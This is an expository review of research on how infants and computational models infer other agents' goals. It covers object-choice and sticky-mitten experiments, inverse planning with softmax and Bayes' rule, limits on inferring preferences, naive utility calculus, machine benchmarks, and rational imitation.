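A rival view is that infants learn to understand other people's actions by acting themselves, so at first they see goals only in actions they can perform. Much of the evidence comes from the object-choice test. In the original version, which the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998, infants watch a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. The toys then swap places, and the hand reaches either for the same toy in its new position or for the other toy, which is now where the first one was. Infants of six and nine months look longer when the hand takes the other toy, even though the arm moves as it did before, so they seem to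 have noticed which toy the person was reaching for.

Infants usually begin to reach for and grasp objects at four to five months, not long before they pass this test. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews studies of infants' eye movements that found a similar pattern. Four-month-olds, who could not yet grasp, did not look ahead to the target of a reach, but infants of six months and older did. In another study, infants watched a hand open wide for a large ball or pinch its fingers for a small one. Six-month-olds looked ahead to the correct ball when the hand opened wide, but only infants of eight and ten months did so when it pinched, a grip infants learn to make at around eight months. These are correlations, and infants who have had more practice have also had more time to watch other people.

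In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave three-month-olds mittens and toys covered in Velcro, so that a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy. After playing with these "sticky mittens", the infants passed a version of the object-choice test in which the adult wore the same mittens, while infants who had not played with them did not pass. Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions* (2014), compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who only watched them in use, and found that only those who used them benefited. Ten-month-olds who learned to fetch a toy with a cane also understood an adult's use of a cane better than those who had watched somebody else learn.

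Butterfill's conjecture that infants find goals by running motor processes in reverse would explain these results. It draws on the motor theory of goal tracking, which he and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia defend. When someone prepares to grasp a cup, her motor system represents the outcome (grasping the cup) as well as the movements that lead to it. If watching another person reach sets off the same kind of representation, the observer's own motor system has identified the goal. In *Origins of Mind*, Butterfill argues that in their first nine months, infants can track a goal only if they can perform a similar enough action around the time they see it. He draws part of his support from mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform a similar one. There is also some evidence from adults. Magnetic stimulation over the part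 of the brain that controls the hand, but not over the part that controls the leg, impaired their ability to look ahead while watching a hand reach.

The snaking arm is a problem for this theory because no infant could plan such a reach. The central puzzle of *Goals and Targets* (Butterfill, 2021) is why infants' own abilities limit some of their goal tracking but not all of it. Butterfill's lectures suggest that in the exceptions infants are tracking a target (the object something is heading for) rather than a goal (the outcome the agent is trying to bring about). Grasping a cup and knocking it over have the same target but different goals. This distinction is useful because infants could pass the object-choice test by tracking targets alone, but it doesn't explain the snaking arm so easily. Knowing which object an arm is heading for gives an observer no reason to be surprised that it moved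 something else unnecessarily on the way. To be surprised, the observer has to compare what the arm did with what it could have done.

Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, raises another difficulty. If an infant experiences her own actions only as light, sound and movement, it is unclear where she would get the notion that she has goals herself. Southgate suggests that the observer first identifies a goal from clues in the action, and only then uses the motor system to simulate how the agent will reach it. This would explain why disrupting the motor system affects looking ahead, and why practice matters most in studies that measure looking ahead. It would also let infants recognise goals in actions they can't perform. A brain study, *Goal representation in the infant brain* (2014), supports that last point, reporting that a region at the front of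 the parietal lobe represents goals without matching the observed action to one of the infant's own.

### Before the first grasp

If infants learn from their own reaching that people act efficiently, then three-month-olds, who do not yet reach for objects, should not expect efficient action. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested this with Velcro mittens. One group of 20 infants spent three minutes with the mittens and some toys. A second group wore mittens without Velcro, and a third had no training. All of them then watched a person in a mitten reach over a barrier for a ball. After the barrier was removed, the person reached either along the same arc as before or straight across the table.

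Only the infants with the sticky mittens looked longer at the arc. The infants needed practice, but this does not show that the rival view is right, because nothing had stood in their way during training. They had no chance to learn that people go around obstacles and stop doing so when the obstacles are gone. An infant who had linked her own movements to their results would have learned only about unobstructed reaches. Skerry and colleagues conclude that the training helped infants see what the person was reaching for, and that they already expected people to reach for things efficiently.

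They repeated the experiment with 52 more infants, all of whom used sticky mittens. For half, the barrier stood between the person and the ball, and these infants again looked longer at the unnecessary arc. For the other half, the barrier stood beyond the ball, so the arc had never served a purpose, and these infants showed no preference. Both groups saw the same test movements, so the training had not just made arcs look odd. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.045).

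If this reading is right, untrained infants should also notice inefficiency when they can tell what an action is for. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, looked for actions whose purpose would be easier to see. They suspected that three-month-olds have trouble understanding grasping. An infant can see a hand close on a ball from above and the ball rise with it, but she can't see the ball's weight or the force of the grip, so if she has never picked anything up, she may not understand how a grasp works. Liu and colleagues also filmed a person reaching over a barrier and touching a ball, which lit up and made a soft sound. In another version, the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. The table gives the average looking times in the test, when the barrier was gone.

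| What infants saw before the test | Infants | Arc | Straight reach | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts the ball | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s | No |
| Bare hand lifts the ball | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s | Yes (p = 0.043) |
| Touch lights the ball | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Touch lights the ball, barrier not in the way | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s | Yes, reversed (p = 0.032) |
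| Ball lights after a gap and a delay | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s | No |
| Touch lights the ball (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Ball lights after a gap and a delay (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s | No |

These infants could not yet reach for objects and had no training. They still responded to the efficiency of a reach when touching the ball visibly changed it, but not when a small gap separated the action from its effect. Liu and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and researchers who did not know what each infant was watching. The evidence from lifting is weaker because the results for the bare hand and the gloved hand did not differ reliably.

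Liu and colleagues suggest that mittens help because they make picking something up a simpler event, in which touching the object is enough. This would also explain an odd pattern in the training studies. Infants who had used the mittens attributed goals only to a person who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, yet they could do so even when the reach went over an unfamiliar barrier. If the training had taught them what a goal is, it should have helped with bare hands too. They may instead have learned that mittens stick to toys, which is enough to make sense of a mittened reach over a barrier but not a bare-handed reach.

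It is still unclear how much these infants understand about effort. Liu and colleagues concede that three-month-olds may not expect efficient action. The infants may instead track objects in the path of a reach, and look longer when one has disappeared and the reach is otherwise the same.

In *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, Gredebäck and Melinder (2011) measured the pupils of 12 four-month-olds, since pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, while the infants watched one adult feed another a piece of banana with a spoon. In the odd version, the feeder put the banana on the back of the other person's hand, and she leaned forward and ate it. In some films a barrier blocked the way to her mouth, so the hand was the sensible place for the banana. In others the barrier stood out of the way. Ten infants' pupils widened when the barrier was out of the way, compared with six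 when it blocked the mouth. The average difference was significant (p = 0.03). Only two of the infants had ever eaten from a spoon, so personal experience can't explain much of this, although most had regularly watched other people eat.

When the scene had no barrier, the four-month-olds' pupil responses did not differ between feeding the mouth and feeding the hand. Six-month-olds' responses did differ in an earlier study. Gredebäck and Melinder think the barrier may have helped the younger infants compare the two routes, or that without it the infants saw the hand as an acceptable place to put the banana. It is hard to say more with 12 infants, and the researchers did not directly test whether adding a barrier increased the difference.

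### What practice contributes

Infants can respond to the efficiency of an action before they can perform it. The evidence comes from infants who can't yet grasp, and it makes the strictest motor view hard to defend. Liu and colleagues combined their five experiments with five by Skerry and colleagues and found that sensitivity to efficiency appears without training, but more robustly when infants have used sticky mittens or when the action has an obvious effect. An earlier experiment with slightly older infants supports the same conclusion. In a study by Woodward, young infants had failed to attribute a goal to an unfamiliar hand movement, but Kiraly (2003) reports that they did so once the movement had a conspicuous effect.

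Findings on infants who cannot yet reach seemed to contradict each other, so Liu and Almeida (2023) reanalysed them in *Knowing before doing*. Infants came to expect efficient reaches for particular objects after using sticky mittens, but under some conditions untrained infants expected them too. The two findings are compatible if practice is one of several ways to learn what a reach achieves. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, still regard the motor system's own contribution as unresolved. Using mittens gives infants the feel of a movement, but it also shows them what causes what and how often, and the training studies do not separate these sources of information.

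Nearly all of this evidence rests on looking times. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 studies of 1,899 infants and concluded that infants look longer both at things that look new and at things that conflict with their expectations, and that the two effects are independent. This counters the objection that longer looking only ever means that something looks new, but it doesn't show where the expectations come from. The studies also covered infants' understanding of objects, not only of people.

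### Efficiency or preference

In the object-choice test, the hand reaches straight for an object with nothing in the way. Without a detour, it is not obvious how infants identify the object as the goal. The usual explanation was that the hand keeps returning to the same object. But in several studies only one object was present at first, and infants had no expectation about what the agent would do when a second one appeared. Luo and Baillargeon, who first reported this, thought the infants did attribute a goal but could not use it because they didn't know which object the agent preferred.

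Mikolaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate doubted this. New options appear all the time, and attributing a goal would do little to help an observer predict behavior if the observer had to abandon that goal with each new option. Someone watching a man run for a bus still knows what he is doing when a taxi pulls up. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, they proposed that the infants had never attributed a goal, because an agent that goes straight to the only object in sight has neither chosen it over another nor adjusted its path to get there.

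The agent in the experiment, a red block, had to go round a wall to reach the only object there, so that nine-month-olds saw evidence of efficiency but none of preference. In the test, the object had moved to the other side and a new one had taken its place. The 16 infants looked for an average of 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 when it went to the old one, and 12 of them looked longer at the new choice. Another 16 infants saw the block take the same curved path with no wall there, and their looking times did not differ reliably (5.1 seconds against 6.0). The same was true of 16 infants who saw the block take a needlessly wide detour (7.6 against 9.7). This third group had also seen the block pass the wall every time, so the first group can't have inferred the goal merely from seeing the block ignore one thing in favour of another.

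Efficient action was therefore enough for infants to attribute a goal and to keep expecting the agent to pursue it. The groups were small, and the differences between them were only modestly reliable (p values between 0.02 and 0.05). Hernik and Southgate infer that choosing one object over another is a separate clue to a goal, and that infants rely on it in Woodward's test. If so, the test reveals little about whether infants judge efficiency, and a three-month-old who fails it may still be able to judge it. Hernik and Southgate leave open whether infants would attribute a goal to an agent that consistently chose one object but took a needlessly long path to it.

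### Monkeys and familiar actions

Other primates also seem to judge actions by their efficiency, though perhaps over a narrower range. In *The evolution of social cognition*, Rochat, Serra, Fadiga and Gallese (2008) measured how long macaques looked at an experimenter's reaches. Like human infants, the monkeys reacted to a roundabout reach once nothing stood in the way, but only when the action was familiar to them.

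This fits the motor theory, of which Vittorio Gallese is a main proponent, better than anything from the infant studies does. But a macaque that grasps food every day has planned the movement, watched other animals do it and learned what it achieves, and any of these kinds of familiarity could help it judge a reach. Recordings from mirror neurons suggest that the result matters more than the movement. Some of these cells respond when a monkey sees pliers close on an object, even pliers that need a different hand movement, but only after the monkey has had a lot of experience with the tool.

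A snaking arm could also help separate these possibilities in macaques, which know what a grasp is for but have never made one that way. If they judged its efficiency as the infants seem to have done, knowing the purpose of a grasp would be enough to judge its efficiency, even without experience of making the movement.

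## Goal inference as a calculation in a maze

In most of the infant experiments, an action is either efficient or not, depending on whether the circle needs to jump. Everyday detours vary in size, so an observer has to judge how large one can be before it counts against a goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the efficiency principle into a formula that gives each possible goal a probability, and compared the results with adults' judgements. They took the structure of their model from the work on the jumping circle, so it has no separate term for what the agent believes.

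The method is called inverse planning. It resembles Butterfill's idea of planning in reverse, except that the observer asks which goal would have made a planner *most likely* to do what the agent did.

### Aliens, walls and three letters

Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched short films of a small circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The experimenters told them that scientists had filmed members of an intelligent alien species, each on its way to a different goal. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. Aliens could not pass through walls but could pass through gaps in them. There were 99 different films, and each stopped before the circle reached a goal. The viewer then chose the likeliest goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale, from equally likely to extremely unlikely.

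A wall rose from the bottom edge of the grid, and on its far side were A, in the upper right corner, and B, in the lower right. When the wall was solid, the circle had to go around the top to reach either corner, so viewers rated A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall and turned. When the wall had a gap, the circle could have taken a shortcut through it to B. If it went around the top anyway, viewers rated B less likely well before it turned towards either corner. Its movement was the same as with the solid wall, and only the alternatives differed, as in the control conditions of the infant experiments. If the circle then turned down towards B, viewers quickly switched to B.

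### From costs to probabilities

The model assigns a cost to every step until the agent reaches its goal. Moving one square horizontally or vertically has a cost of 1, and moving diagonally has a cost of √2, the length of the diagonal. Standing still also has a cost of 1, so waiting adds to the total.

An agent that never erred would always take the cheapest route. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model uses a softmax rule, which makes cheap actions more probable but leaves expensive ones possible:

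$$P(a \mid g, s) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the situation and $g$ is a goal. $C_g(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of reaching $g$ if the agent starts with $a$. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action $a'$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks low-cost actions. An agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always takes the lowest-cost action. When $\beta = 1$, each extra unit of cost makes an action about 2.7 times less likely.

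That rule runs from goals to actions. To go the other way, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid g, s)\,P(g \mid s)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g', s)\,P(g' \mid s)}$$

The prior, $P(g \mid s)$, is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the agent acted. The softmax rule gives $P(a \mid g, s)$. The sum runs over all the goals $g'$ that the observer considers possible. The result, $P(g \mid a, s)$, is the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action. For a path of several steps, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

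An action raises the probability of a goal if it would have been a good way to reach that goal and a poor way to reach the others. An action can take a lot of effort and still reveal little, because adding the same amount of effort to every option leaves the probabilities unchanged. Baker and colleagues give the example of a restaurant cook fetching two raw eggs. This is equally a step towards a frittata or a soufflé, so an observer who sees only the eggs still has to rely on the prior.

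### How closely the model matched people

Suppose a woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next stop. Baker and colleagues built a version of the model for each explanation. The first gives the agent a single fixed goal and treats any detour as noise. The second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows an errand on the way to the final goal. For comparison, they added a simple rule that involves no planning over the whole path and takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved towards.

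They ran two more experiments. In one, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point on it. In the other, 23 participants saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each version's results and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The calculation guards against favoring a version just for having more adjustable numbers.

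| Version of the model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule reaches a correlation of 0.96 in the same experiment, almost as high as inverse planning's 0.97, because in most of the films the circle's latest move already points to the goal that its whole path suggests. The evidence for inverse planning comes from the films where the latest move and the whole path suggest different things. When the circle had gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest moves pointed equally to A and B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule rated them about equally likely. People were still taking into account that the circle had not taken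 the short cut through the gap.

The efficiency principle leaves open whether an inefficient action counts against a goal or points to a hidden reason for the detour. The experiment on new routes also bears on this question. An observer can weigh the two possibilities with Bayes' rule. Consider someone who usually walks straight home from work but sometimes strays a little. One could invent an errand to explain every small deviation, so the model gives complicated goals a lower prior. The errand becomes the better explanation when the detour is large, or when the walker passes the same shop again from a different starting point. Like the model, people expected an alien to repeat a detour if its earlier detours had been long and had all passed through one spot, but not if a wall explained the bend in its path.

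The version with changing goals matches people's answers best in the first two experiments but fails in the third. Baker and colleagues think that people choose the kind of goal that suits the behaviour they see. Without using anyone's answers, they calculated which version made the films in each experiment most probable, and it was always the version that matched people best. This is a good argument, though they made it to explain a puzzle their results had already raised. They also note that the calculation doesn't show whether people reason from a theory of rational action or run their own planning in reverse, since either could produce the same numbers.

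### Two levers

In the maze, viewers could see every wall and every way around it. A smaller example shows what happens to the inference when viewers can't see how the means work.

A box has a left lever and a right lever. One delivers A and the other delivers B. An agent wants either A or B, and the observer considers both equally likely. Pressing the correct lever costs 1, and pressing the wrong one first brings the total cost to 4. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the agent presses the left lever.

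If the observer knows that the left lever delivers A, the softmax rule gives

$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.95, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-1} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.05.$$

Since the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The observer can be fairly sure of the goal before anything comes out of the box.

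Now suppose the observer is only 80% confident that the box works this way, but thinks the agent knows how it works. If the agent wants A, the probability of a left press is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, and the probability of A drops to about 0.77. An observer who has no idea which lever does what gives each arrangement a probability of one half. A left press is then equally likely whichever goal the agent has, so the observer learns nothing about the goal and the probability of A stays at 0.5, even if the agent acted with perfect efficiency.

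If A then drops out of the box, the observer learns what the left lever does. Whether this also reveals the goal depends on whether the agent already knew how the box worked. An agent that knew would probably have pressed left only if it wanted A, so the probability of A returns to 0.95. An agent that was guessing could expect an average cost of 2.5 from either lever, whichever goal it had. It was therefore equally likely to press left for either goal, and the probability of A stays at 0.5. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the agent knew, the probability is about 0.73. The agent's next move may help, since a guesser that wanted B will probably go on to press the right lever.

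Changing the numbers in the example brings out what an observer needs:

- *A list of possible goals.* If the left lever also delivers a third thing, C, at the same cost, and C was equally likely beforehand, the probability of A falls to 0.49. If the agent wants C but the observer hasn't thought of it, the calculation still returns 0.95 for A. Bayes' rule shares out the probability among the goals on the list, however poor the list is.
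- *Known options and costs.* The figure of 0.95 comes from the difference in cost between the two levers. If the observer thinks that correcting a mistake is easy, so that pressing the wrong lever first costs only 2 in all, A comes out at 0.73.
- *A competent and informed agent.* A lower $\beta$ weakens the inference, and at $\beta = 0$ a press reveals nothing. The agent also has to know what the levers do, or its choice won't reflect its goal.

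In the maze, the experimenters supplied almost all of what viewers needed to infer a goal. They marked the goals with letters, drew the walls and described the aliens as intelligent. The model included the assumptions that the aliens could see the whole maze and that each move took them where they meant to go. Viewers' agreement with the model therefore shows that people can weigh effort correctly once they have this information, but it doesn't show how they get it.

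### Agents that err or don't know the way

An observer can relax some of these conditions by modelling the agent's limits. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume an agent that plans only part of the way ahead and replans as it goes. The observer can still recognise such an agent's goal when it walks into a dead end and has to turn back. Their program inferred goals more accurately than earlier methods did, including from failed attempts. This matters for helping someone, which is best done before their plan goes wrong.

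*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes several kinds of mistakes. An agent may be mistaken about the goal, stop planning too early, or intend the right action and do another. The softmax rule covers only the last kind, which are low-level errors in carrying out an action. The paper also assumes that the agent and the observer share a model of the environment, so both know what every action does, even though the agent may still make mistakes. In the lever example, this assumption raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

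To drop that assumption, the observer has to infer what the agent believes as well as what it wants. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended their model to infer both from the agent's actions in a single calculation. This is the step from teleological to mental explanation that Csibra and Gergely described. It makes each action more ambiguous, because more combinations of belief and desire can explain it.

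If the observer knows that the agent is informed, however, she can learn how something works by watching. In the lever example, an observer who knows that the agent wants A and understands the box can conclude from a left press that the left lever delivers A, again with a probability of 0.95. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this kind of learning in a treasure hunt. Players had to fetch a particular chest, often from behind a coloured barrier, and only one wizard of each colour held the amulet that opened the barrier. They didn't know which wizard had it, but they knew that another player, controlled by the computer, did. At each step they could watch the other player move, for a small penalty, or move themselves, for a larger one.

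Ying and colleagues analysed the games of 206 people. On one map, people watched the other player for 2.9 steps on average, stopping at about the point where its turn revealed which wizard it was heading for. With two more wizards on the same map, its path stayed ambiguous for longer and people watched for 7 steps. On another map, they stopped after about four steps, once the other player was clearly going for a chest that didn't require the amulet they themselves needed. Across the maps, the number of steps people watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that infers goals by inverse planning and weighs the benefits of watching against the drawbacks. Versions of the model missing either part fitted poorly. People tended to watch a step or two longer than the model predicted, perhaps because a single step by the other player might have been a mistake.

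These players already knew that wizards held amulets and what the amulets opened, so they only had to infer where the amulet was. Someone who didn't know that amulets existed would have seen a figure walk up to a wizard for no apparent reason.

### Wanting and choosing badly

So far the observer has known how competent the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that she can't work that out from behaviour too, even if she knows exactly what the agent would do in every state of its world.

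They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives the value to the agent of each action in each state. The planner turns those values into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in each state, so it contains all of the agent's good sense and biases. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that $p(R) = \pi$. But every reward function has a planner that fits, because a planner can produce $\pi$ regardless of the rewards.

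Someone who always presses the lever that delivers A may want A and choose well, want to avoid A and choose as badly as she can, or not care about anything and simply press that lever. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases. The softmax rule allows the same ambiguity if $\beta$ can be negative, which describes an agent that prefers inefficient routes to its goal. At $\beta = -1$, the left press that made A 95% likely makes B 95% likely instead.

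Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual response to having too many explanations, preferring the simplest, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for "values nothing, and has this policy built in" or "values doing exactly what it does, and always takes the most rewarding action" is hardly longer than a program for the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than these, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Reversing both the sign of the rewards and the direction of the planner in a sensible explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

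These results hold for any programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which is a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *longer* than the silly ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment on the anchoring bias, for example, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem remains without it, since the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

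All the explanations predict the same behaviour, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them. An observer who wants to help does, because helping could mean giving a person A or keeping A away from her. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the helper does, the loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one of them.

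In Csibra and Gergely's kitchen example, watching a friend in other situations will usually settle whether they are filling a cup or emptying a bottle, but more observation of this kind can't settle whether somebody is pursuing a goal well or its opposite badly. For that, the observer has to assume something about what the agent is likely to value or how well it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what would count as choosing well, and behaviour alone can't supply them.

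The maze model makes two assumptions about the agent. The first is that $\beta$ is positive, which rules out agents that work against their own goals or ignore them. The second is that the agent's goal is one of the three marked in the maze, which rules out an agent that simply values taking exactly the actions it takes. With these assumptions, the calculation gives sensible answers.

The first assumption is too simple for real people. As *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes, the softmax rule can account for deviations from the best choice only if they aren't systematic. Suppose a man who wants B presses the left lever three mornings in a row out of habit. The rule treats the presses as three independent choices, so each one raises the probability that he wants A, which ends up above 0.999. One repair is to build particular biases into the planner. Armstrong and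 Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with faults such as short-sighted planning. This works for biases the observer already knows about. Another approach they mention starts from a planner close to the softmax rule and adjusts it to fit a person who errs consistently.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. The efficiency principle is a good candidate for such an assumption. It would also explain why infants in Liu and Spelke's experiment expected even an apparently aimless ball to take the low jump over a new barrier. But the proof doesn't show that the principle is inborn. An infant might also learn from her own actions what it is like to want something and try to get it, and the proof leaves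 out this source of information.

### What effort reveals about value

Pressing the left lever can show that an agent wants A, but not how much. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues proposed in 2016 that people work this out with a naive utility calculus, an everyday version of economic reasoning. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, set out its three assumptions: people act to get the most utility they can; utility is the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the action, or $U = R - C$; and the cost depends on the agent and the situation, which together determine how much effort the action takes.

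It follows that effort the situation requires is evidence that the agent values the outcome, because an agent that goes to a lot of trouble must think it worthwhile. Only *needless* effort was evidence against a goal in the experiments with the jumping circle.

Liu and colleagues showed 80 ten-month-olds animations of a character that could visit two others, for example a square and a triangle. The square jumped and made a noise, and the character set off towards it. A barrier then fell in the way. The character jumped over a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped over a medium barrier but turned back at a high one. The square must therefore be worth more to the character than a low jump and less than a medium one, while the triangle is worth more than a medium jump. In the test, the character stood between the square and the triangle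 with no barriers and went to one of them.

The infants looked longer when it chose the square. Higher jumps also involve longer and faster movements, so a second experiment used ramps of different steepness. A third used gaps of different widths, after showing the infants a ball that rolled off the edge of each gap and shattered.

| What stood in the way | Infants | Looking time, less valued target chosen | Looking time, more valued target chosen | p value |
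|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.019 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.015 (one-tailed) |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.018 (one-tailed) |

Each experiment is modest evidence alone, but the three are more convincing together because the result held with three kinds of obstacle, and Liu and colleagues had registered the last experiment in advance. The character approached both targets equally often, turned back equally often, and made the same pleased or neutral sounds for both, so the infants couldn't have picked out its favourite by counting visits.

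The infants may have used a simpler method than subtracting costs from rewards, however. They all saw the character jump the medium barrier for the triangle and refuse it for the square, and could have concluded that it preferred the triangle by comparing just these two events. They would still have needed some grasp of cost, to see that these two barriers were alike and the others were not, but they wouldn't have needed to weigh it against a reward. An experiment in which the two targets never shared an obstacle of the same size would distinguish these possibilities. Liu and colleagues argue that infants do weigh cost against reward, because in their comparison of computer models, only a model with general quantities for both fitted these results and several earlier ones.

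Researchers do not yet know what the infants treat as a cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be the effort an agent feels, the physical work of moving a body, or both. Adults also recognise costs that involve no force, such as mental effort and risk, but nobody has shown that infants do. This limits what a young observer can infer from effort. If a task is hard because it takes concentration, for example, she may see only someone sitting still.

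### Machines as observers

Computer scientists have adapted the infant experiments into tests for machines, including the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, both from 2021. A program processes films of animated figures pursuing goals, then scores how unexpected a new event is. The score serves the same purpose as an infant's looking time. AGENT covers efficient action, hidden obstacles, preferences, and trade-offs between effort and reward. In the first results on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, neural networks that had learned from examples did not show the infants' pattern of expectations. On AGENT, a model based on inverse planning generalized better to new kinds of scene than a neural network did. A Bayesian planning model later got nearly everything right on most of the Baby Intuitions tasks, but its designers had built in the assumption that agents plan, which the neural networks would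 have had to learn.

More recent comparisons replace the shapes with bodies and solid objects. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, point out that earlier models treat an agent as a dot on a grid. This is good enough for directing someone to a landmark, but if she uses a wheelchair, the best route depends on her body and the ground. The agent in their model has limbs and either picks up and places blocks or steps and jumps across platforms. As in the maze, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, which is now the energy of the movements.

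The model also simulates gravity. In one problem, an agent can pull out a red block so that the blocks it was supporting fall where they need to be. A planner that ignores gravity can't find this short cut, so it can't identify pulling out the red block as an efficient move. When Shah and colleagues removed gravity from the model, it matched people's judgements less well. In their first experiment, sixty people inferred goals and actions from scenes with blocks. Across the experiments, the full model matched people's judgements better than OpenAI's GPT-5 did, and better than simple rules about how far objects had moved.

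GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the newest models would do. The planning model also had an advantage, because it started with a description of the objects, the agent's possible actions and the laws that govern falling blocks.

A language model may be more useful for listing the possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one this way for a robot arm that learns from one to three demonstrations. In one task, a person puts kitchen utensils into a pot, upright and in order of size, but nobody tells the robot what the task is. A language model trained on images and text proposes explanations as short programs that state goals, steps and constraints. A planner then scores each explanation by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that explanation were true, and the language model uses the scores to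 propose better ones. Once the system has chosen an explanation, the robot plans its own movements for a new room with different objects.

The robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than with methods that used the language model but did not check for rationality. Zandonati and colleagues stress that the planner also depends on the language model. So many programs fit a single demonstration that the search fails without prior assumptions about what people are likely to want, and they rely on the language model to supply these.

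The planner can currently represent only picking up, moving and placing objects. If the demonstrator pressed a button to release a lid, the planner could not infer the purpose of the press, and an explanation that included the press would score no better than one that left it out.

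## The lamp switched on with the forehead

Infants who watch an adult use an unfamiliar device often have the same difficulty as the robot's planner. They may not know whether the result they see depended on the adult's movement. In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff tested whether infants would later copy such an action. An adult leaned forward and touched a box with the forehead, and the box lit up. A week later, two thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, while no infant did in a control group that had not seen the demonstration.

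The infants could have pressed the box more easily with a hand, so if they assume that people act efficiently, it is surprising that they copied the adult and used their foreheads. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suspected that the infants, who could see that the adult's hands were free, concluded that she had a good reason for not using them.

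### Free hands and full hands

To test this idea, the experimenters had the adult pretend to be cold and ask for a blanket. In front of 13 infants, she hung it over her shoulders and left her hands in view. In front of 14 others, she held it closed with both hands, which gave her an obvious reason to use her head. She then lit a lamp three times by touching it with her forehead. A week later, each infant had 20 seconds with the lamp. The experimenters counted a head action if the infant's head touched the lamp or came within ten centimetres of it.

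Nine of the 13 infants (69%) copied the head action when the adult's hands had been free, but only three of the 14 (21%) did when her hands had been full. *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) reports these percentages. The text of the earlier conference paper gives 75% and 27%, but its counts and statistical test match the later figures.

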